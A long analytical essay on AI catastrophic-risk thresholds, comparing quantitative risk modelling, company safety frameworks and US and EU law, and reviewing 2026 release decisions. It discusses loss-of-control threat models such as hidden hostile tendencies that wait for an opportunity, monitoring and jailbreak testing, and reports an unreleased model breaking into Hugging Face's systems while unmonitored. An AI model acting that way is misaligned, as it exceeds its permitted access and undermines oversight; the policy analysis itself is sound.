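*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general procedure. The researchers, from SaferAI, first choose a scenario and estimate how many attackers without AI there would be, how many attempts each would make in a year, how likely each step would be to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. They then pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and ask experts how these values would change if attackers had a model that could do all the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a low and a high value,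 and a level of confidence, then discusses the guesses with the others and may revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the results.

To check the process, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, though it was only one expert, in a field with plentiful data. The procedure also takes experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario. To save time, the researchers had an AI model answer as various experts, and its answers closely followed the trends in the answers of one of two human groups.

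A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the procedure to cyberattacks and separates three effects of AI: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. It expresses the risk as expected economic damage per year, which is sensible for most cybercrime but doesn't show how many people would die if water or electricity failed for months.

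Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure favours scenarios that resemble past attacks and doesn't allow for the number of attackers rising as success becomes more likely, an effect that Righetti considers important. They also say it probably underestimates total harm when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of it, so they recommend modelling those outcomes separately. The procedure is therefore weakest for decisions about a system that might kill a large share of the population.

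*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same six steps to the biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI can help with the parts of an attack that need information, but other parts involve physical barriers and skills that people learn by practice. Analysts therefore can't simply use a score on a knowledge test to raise the estimated chance of success at every step, and how to translate scores into chances of success remains a major unsolved problem.

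### Can the data support such numbers?

Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of unwritten laboratory skills make it hard to measure uplift rigorously, or even to set a credible baseline.

A single success rate also hides large differences among attackers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone individuals mainly gain information and still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use what they learn. Insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain little in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement could matter more for them. The work also warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer studies and laboratory trials, though an analyst would have to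 combine them.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, write that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range rather than a clear cutoff. Asking experts may be unavoidable where data are sparse, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the proper use and limits of this method for advanced AI are underexplored. Many analysts avoid explicit probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that they usually describe uncertainty in words or explore several scenarios.

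The estimated probability of an event that has never happened can depend heavily on the statistical method. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts a frequentist, who may give such an event a probability of zero, with a Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and therefore gives it some probability. From the same record of fifty years without an attack, a frequentist could estimate a 0% chance of an attack each year, a Bayesian using Laplace's rule would estimate 1.9%, and a cautious regulator who wanted an upper limit would say 6%. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without.

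These objections are a strong reason not to treat a low estimate as proof that a release is safe. They are less of a reason to avoid using estimates to compare options, such as the same system with and without open weights, because many of the doubtful inputs are the same for both. Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a calculation predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks but losses stay flat, somebody should revise it. This check works for frequent crimes, but an estimate of 0.3% a year implies one event in about 330 years, and no developer can wait that long to learn whether the estimate was right.

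### Systems that act on their own

The formula suits misuse because separate people make separate attempts, and because there is some record of how often people have tried to commit mass murder. Neither is true of an AI system that acts against human control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that the usual calculation fails at every stage because there is no established way to divide the path to disaster into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of what systems tend to do are too immature to supply the missing probabilities. AI agents have acted maliciously on a small scale, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from those incidents.

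Marginal risk means little here too. Murray and colleagues note that there is no baseline risk of loss of control without AI, so all of the risk comes from AI systems.

Attempts by copies of one system would also be far from independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has given a system a hidden tendency to attack people, and its developer runs a million copies. There is then a 99% chance that no copy has the tendency and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is 10,000 hostile copies, but that outcome would hardly ever occur. If all the copies had the tendency, they might also wait for a good opportunity to attack, in which case a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

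*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers methods that don't need these probabilities. In systems-theoretic process analysis, engineers map who or what is supposed to control a system and ask how each control could fail or do harm. In the functional resonance analysis method, they look for dangers that build up through ordinary variations in daily work, without any single failure. Both methods may reveal weaknesses that a developer can fix, but neither produces a risk estimate to compare with a limit. The case for relying on capability is therefore stronger for risks from systems acting on their own than for risks from misuse.

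### Limits in other industries

Even if a developer had a believable estimate, it would still need to know how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have given very different answers. Koessler and colleagues describe several.

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Murray and colleagues calculate that this is one such event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. If 100 million people each used an AI system for an hour a day, the same limit per hour of use would allow 36 catastrophes a year. An AI limit would therefore have to apply to a whole year of use by everyone, and probably to the whole world, since a pandemic or a cyberattack can cross any border.

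Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the risk that a plant poses to a member of the public. It treats an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In the worked case, 40,000 expected deaths among 8.2 billion people give each person a risk of about five in a million, which is between the two limits. By this standard, the risk of a global catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would be unacceptable if its annual probability were above one in 1,000, and broadly acceptable if it were below one in 100,000.

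That standard treats a million deaths in one event the same as a million separate deaths. Many regulators think that a single large disaster is worse, so they also set limits for society as a whole, which they can draw as a curve showing the permitted frequency for each number of deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit is especially steep. It allows a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, and the permitted chance falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths grows tenfold, so for 1,000 deaths it is one in a billion.

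If the Dutch curve were extended to a million deaths, it would permit one such event every quadrillion years. The worked case exceeds that limit by a factor of 40 trillion, although it falls only in the middle band of the British test for individuals. Calculations like those of Righetti or Murray and colleagues could never show that a risk was below that limit. The curve was designed for power stations, and extending it this far mainly shows that its steepness can't be applied to AI without thought.

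Countries and industries also set different limits on the acceptable probability of the same death toll. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Many regulators require risks between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This principle comes from British workplace law of 1974, and critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation. Under ALARP, a developer whose AI system fell between the two levels could release it only after adding every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to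 the deaths it would prevent. If the risk were unacceptable, the cost of safeguards could not justify releasing the system without them.

Regulators have mostly set risk limits based on risks people already accept, such as driving, or by copying other industries. Few have compared costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did so by calculating how much revenue airlines earn for each death in aviation, using revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would capture the value of AI, because much of the benefit of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it possible. Setting a limit for AI would therefore require an explicit judgement about how much benefit could justify a given chance of catastrophe.

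### How much weight a risk limit should carry

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform capability thresholds without deciding them alone, but they see advantages in such limits. A limit expressed in expected deaths can apply equally to biology and hacking, whereas two capability thresholds chosen separately may permit very different levels of danger. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a profitable system is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. And a company that must meet a risk limit, rather than install a particular safeguard, has a reason to look for cheaper and more effective safeguards.

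They would not base the decision on the limit alone because the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weaknesses in society's defences. General-purpose AI also has so many uses that nobody can foresee all the consequences.

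A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. In the worked case, a company could get almost any answer by choosing favourable values for a few uncertain inputs. One remedy is to have outside assessors each estimate only one stage of an attack, so that none can steer the total.

Under this approach, a company whose estimate is above the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Or it might have to arrange another round of thorough tests, perhaps by outsiders. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too permissive if the benefits were substantial or it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. Allowing this is hard to reconcile with the worry about self-serving estimates, since a company can usually find a reason to distrust a number it dislikes. Requiring an outside body to approve any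 such exception would help.

Raman and colleagues put more emphasis on caution, recommending thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimates. They prefer to set imperfect thresholds early and err on the side of safety. Koessler and colleagues also think the margin should grow with the size and permanence of the harm. For a global catastrophe, this could justify a capability threshold far below the point at which the best estimate of the risk crosses the limit.

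Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators, rather than companies, set the limit. The public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe while the company collects the revenue, so regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. If regulators don't act, companies should at least set their own limits. American nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals, and AI regulators could do the same. But a national regulator can consult only its own public, and most of the people at risk from a global catastrophe live in other countries.

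## What do company policies and laws require before release?

No regulator has set a limit on the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, so developers mostly work with capability thresholds they set themselves. None of the main company policies or Western laws in force in December 2026 forbids a release simply because a model has reached a dangerous capability. The policies let a developer release such a model after adding safeguards the developer considers sufficient. American state laws mainly require developers to publish and follow their policies, while the European Union can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

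### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, dated 15 April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. Capabilities are High if they "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if they bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

| Capability | High | Critical |
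|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
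| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or keeps up five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |

OpenAI's policy allows the release of a model with a High capability. If that capability is in biology or hacking, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before outsiders can use the model. For High hacking ability, it must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model internally on a large scale. High self-improvement ability requires only stronger security, so it adds no condition on release.

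OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As written, this is stricter than a bar on release because it also stops work inside the company. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, points out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

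OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. No new version appears to have come out by December, although the company had described several new practices by then. OpenAI therefore seems to have used the 2025 text when it classified Astra as Critical in September.

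The commentary's complaint matters less for High capabilities, because the framework describes in some detail how the company should justify a release. Staff list every plausible way the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards that would prevent it, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. They may argue that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would stop those users before they did unacceptable harm, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. For a model that might act on its own, they may argue that it lacks the ability, that its values are reliable, that people would catch it if it misbehaved, or that it has no permissions it could use to do harm. But the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so careful reviewers of the same file could disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

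OpenAI also commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and to treating the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. If it plans to publish the weights, it also commits to retraining the model as an attacker would. These commitments partly address the worry that developers will run easy tests and cite the model's failures as evidence of safety, though the company still decides how much effort is enough.

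The framework measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't creep upwards with each new model. (Other companies' releases can still affect which safeguards OpenAI considers necessary.)

Several routes to mass death have no High or Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that it can measure and that meet its other criteria. It classes help with nuclear weapons as a "research category", partly because studying it properly requires classified information. Long-range autonomy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and its ability to undermine safeguards are also research categories. Evidence of these abilities can lead to stricter precautions, but the framework sets no level at which one of them alone would hold back a model.

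*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI had promised, under an earlier version of the framework, not to release any model above "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a very capable model could still pass. OpenAI used to check the remaining risk by repeating its capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses every question in a test may still answer a determined attacker, and OpenAI called the method flawed when it dropped it in 2025.

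### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic based its first policy, in September 2023, on "if-then" commitments, which required the company to introduce stronger protection if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026, explains that the company wanted a way to deal with risks that did not yet exist but might emerge quickly.

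Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had reached a capability threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones. The policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain such weapons and use them, and the higher one if it could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

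Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has taken its current approach since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The latest version is apparently 3.4, effective 8 July. The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. CB-2 is more relevant to a global catastrophe, since a new disease could evade existing vaccines and treatments.

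Neither threshold bars release. The policy sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's planned safety work, and rules for Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers and its protections against them. It also sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The policy thus relies less on a fixed response to each threshold than on a written argument that people outside the company can read and criticise. Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

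A written argument can account for evidence that a simple threshold misses, such as how well a safeguard works against real attackers. But critics can dispute a written risk assessment for months without showing that a company broke a commitment, whereas anyone can see whether the company released a model without a safeguard it had promised.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

The research organisation METR, which tests advanced models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). The report describes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A model reaches the first level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected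 harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google DeepMind defines the danger as what a model could do without safeguards, but allows release if the safeguards are good enough, so a dangerous capability alone does not rule out release. Its framework also covers models that manipulate people or resist human control, which are not among OpenAI's three tracked capabilities.

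Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework comes closest to a strict rule. It describes scenarios that could end in catastrophe, and Meta assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out.

- If the model gives significant help but not enough to carry out a whole scenario, Meta rates the risk as high. It does not release the model and limits access to a small group of researchers while it works to bring the risk down to moderate.
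- If the model would "uniquely enable" a whole scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, the company promises to "stop development".

Even here, Meta may lift the ban on release once safeguards have reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" further narrows the rule for stopping development. A model could give someone everything needed for an attack and still not trigger the rule if another available tool would do just as well.

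The policies differ in what they promise to do and in what their words mean. METR found that all twelve included safeguards for deployment, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's had neither kind of halt. Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but, by METR's count, no commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. A company with that combination might never trigger its own rule, because a weak test would not reveal the danger. (METR counted Anthropic's version 2.2, which Anthropic has since replaced.)

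Companies can also use the same label for different levels of capability. Microsoft rates a model as critical if it makes it much easier for someone with little skill to build and use a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology, a model must be able to help develop a highly dangerous new threat or do the work without people. The same model could therefore reach Microsoft's highest level but only OpenAI's lower one.

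### American laws and the bars that failed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and allowed the state's attorney general to sue to stop a violation.

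SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer could have released a dangerous model by showing that its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on the cost and scale of their training, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. His objection to the cost threshold resembles the case against relying on training compute alone. That objection was a reason to change which models the bill covered, not to let companies release models that posed an unreasonable risk.

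California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, leaves the decision about release to the developer. Since January 2026, the law has required a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or what a developer must do when it finds them.

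The law requires a company to comply with its own published framework. If the framework forbids releasing a model without a certain safeguard and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company may change its framework, but it must publish any important change and its reasons within 30 days, which gives outsiders a record of weakened promises. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a firm can be penalised for breaking a strict rule but not for never adopting one.

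New York made a similar change within a single bill. The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the original bar on deployment and relies on published frameworks and safety incident reports. Illinois has added an audit law. An auditor can tell the public or the state that a company has not followed its own framework, but this does not give the auditor the power to stop a release.

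The United States has no federal licence for advanced models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal outlined a licensing system in 2023, and in September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. That bill would forbid developers to deploy advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would not necessarily keep a dangerous model off the market. China already requires providers of many public chatbots to register them before launch, but its rules mostly concern the content the chatbots produce.

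### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta announced that it would not. Providers that don't sign must still obey the act and find another way to show that they do.

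A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define levels of systemic risk by what its model can do, and may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of the risk or other suitable measures. The code also requires at least one level "that has not been reached by the model", as quoted by METR. Without this requirement, a developer whose model passed the highest threshold could have no rule for its next model, much as OpenAI had no standard ready for Critical capabilities.

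The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may put the model on the market only if so. This is the closest current rule to a general bar on release. But the company chooses and applies the criteria itself, so the same model could be acceptable to one company but not to another.

The European Commission can overrule the provider. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can request safeguards. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

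A provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission might not act until people are already using it. Withdrawing a model can work if it runs on the provider's servers, at least within Europe, but not if its weights have been published.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Size of harm | Consequence | Who decides | Can an outsider stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
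| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High capability in biology or hacking | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical capability | Same | No further development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Same | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | CB-1 or CB-2 | Catastrophic harm from weapons | Safeguards and a published case about risk | Anthropic | No, but outsiders can review the case |
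| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Critical Capability Level | "Severe", without a number | Safeguards before release | Google DeepMind | No |
| Meta (February 2025) | High or critical risk | "Catastrophic", without a number | No release until the risk falls; no development if Meta can't mitigate a critical risk | Meta | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Unreasonable risk | Mass casualties or $500 million | Release forbidden | Developer, then a court | Yes, through a court |
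| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developer's own thresholds | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Developer | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Unreasonable risk | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Release forbidden | Developer, then a court | Yes, through a court |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Developer's own thresholds | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Developer | No, but the state can seek penalties |
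| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Provider's own risk levels | "Systemic", without a number | Release only if the provider finds the risk acceptable | Provider, then the Commission | Yes, though mostly after release |

No rule in the table has a separate level for an event that kills 10% of humanity. The closest is OpenAI's Critical level for biology, which the company justifies by the danger of "millions of deaths". That is still hundreds of times fewer deaths than 10% of humanity.

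### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot delay them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them, which provides an internal check on the chief executive.

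This arrangement gives the company many chances to be lenient without breaking a rule. It can read an ambiguous result favourably, call a safeguard sufficient, or rewrite the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and lists a revised threshold among the changes in version 3.3. A company may revise its policy often because it is honestly learning, or because it wants the rule to suit its next model. An outsider would find it hard to tell which, unless the company explained each change and published the evidence.

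Self-assessment also depends on the people and money a company gives it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check which account is true, and no law required OpenAI to keep such a team.

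A company can also misjudge its own model in good faith. During testing in July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This mistake is more troubling than a broken promise because better incentives alone would not have prevented it, though a second group of testers with different assumptions might have.

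### The developers' reply and the new checks

Developers answer that rigid rules would soon be out of date. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks. Microsoft similarly defends qualitative thresholds because understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. Developers also know their models better than anyone else, and they can change a safeguard in days, while a legislature may need years.

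They can also point to precautions that a company concerned only with speed would be unlikely to take. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It now monitors training and tests that involve tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

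The case for flexibility is good, but it doesn't explain why the developer should judge its own models. A regulator could also update thresholds regularly and hire people with the relevant expertise, as regulators of aircraft and medicines do. OpenAI introduced its strictest monitoring after the break-in, so that monitoring is better evidence that companies learn from accidents than that they prevent them.

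Some of the new checks operate inside companies. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it reaches outside users. The company also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The first review partly closes the gap between release and internal deployment, because a dangerous model must now be reviewed before the company's own staff can use it. OpenAI says the safety group and the board committee "may" take part in these decisions, so their involvement is not guaranteed.

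Other checks involve outsiders, who can find mistakes that a company's staff have missed. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports, and OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. But OpenAI's framework calls for independent tests only when the company thinks a model warrants them and they are "available and feasible". Testers whom the developer can choose or turn away have less freedom than an auditor appointed by law.

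State laws and the EU's rules have also begun to turn voluntary policies into legal documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code. A company can therefore face penalties in California and questions from the European Commission over a single document that it wrote itself.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI went further and proposed standards for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. This applies the weaker rule to developing more capable models as well as releasing them. To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold,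 the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for regulators' decisions about models that might cause mass death. It measures general ability, so a model that knows a lot about dangerous viruses could score about the same as one whose developer had removed that knowledge from the training data. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.

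## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to apply their policies to models that had reached or come close to a threshold. They released most of these models but usually limited the most dangerous functions to vetted customers. Only some of these decisions followed from the thresholds. Anthropic withheld one model although its policy did not require it to, and OpenAI withheld another because of the way the model behaved.

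### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and decided not to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem.

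Anthropic made the most cautious release decision of the year when it held back Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states in a footnote that the company's safety policy did not require this decision. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known weapons, new weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from hacking. The company was unsure whether the model had reached CB-1 but applied the safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 and that the risk from new weapons would stay low even after a general release.

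Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software, instead of releasing it generally. Those with access included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The company expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Repairing the flaws takes longer than finding them.

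Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the announcement. Mint pointed out that the company had built the model, run the tests and stood to gain if people thought the model was far better than any before it. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay five times the price of the previous model. But Google, a competitor, still joined, which suggests that the warning of danger was not just advertising. AISI's tests on simulated networks that month also supported Anthropic's claim.

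The decision withheld the model from the public, but Anthropic's staff could still use it. They had begun using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. This was Anthropic's first such review.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both have the same weights, and therefore the same underlying abilities, but their safeguards differ.

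Separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5 to do. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting the model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, although it had deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners without the hacking safeguards.

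This arrangement works only if users can't get past the classifiers. Anthropic offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, and outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding one. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic conceded that preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

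### A finding just below CB-2

The tests before this release came closer to a finding about mass death than those in any other case. In one exercise, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI and asked the pairs to protect crops from an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than all three pairs with one. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that such work would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

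However, when five teams tried to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help, every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered new, was too optimistic, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that the model had not crossed CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic still thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

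These two conclusions are compatible only because Anthropic reworded the threshold. In April, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" such a team make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By June, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts the team would otherwise need to recruit. The June finding of significant help would arguably have met the April threshold.

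Anthropic had announced in April that it would probably revise the text. It argued that, on a very literal reading, many models already met the threshold by making people more productive, and that it had meant help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. The new wording fits that explanation. But a model that materially improves a team's chance of building a weapon does more than raise general productivity, and under the new wording the company could report serious help to attackers without reporting that a model had crossed its highest weapons threshold.

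The finding still affected the release. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The company planned to give selected researchers a version without these restrictions. It also acknowledged that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt to get the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights, could have a significant chance of succeeding. Filters do not address that danger, and barring the public release would not have removed it, because Anthropic would still have had weights to steal.

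### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States. The order used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

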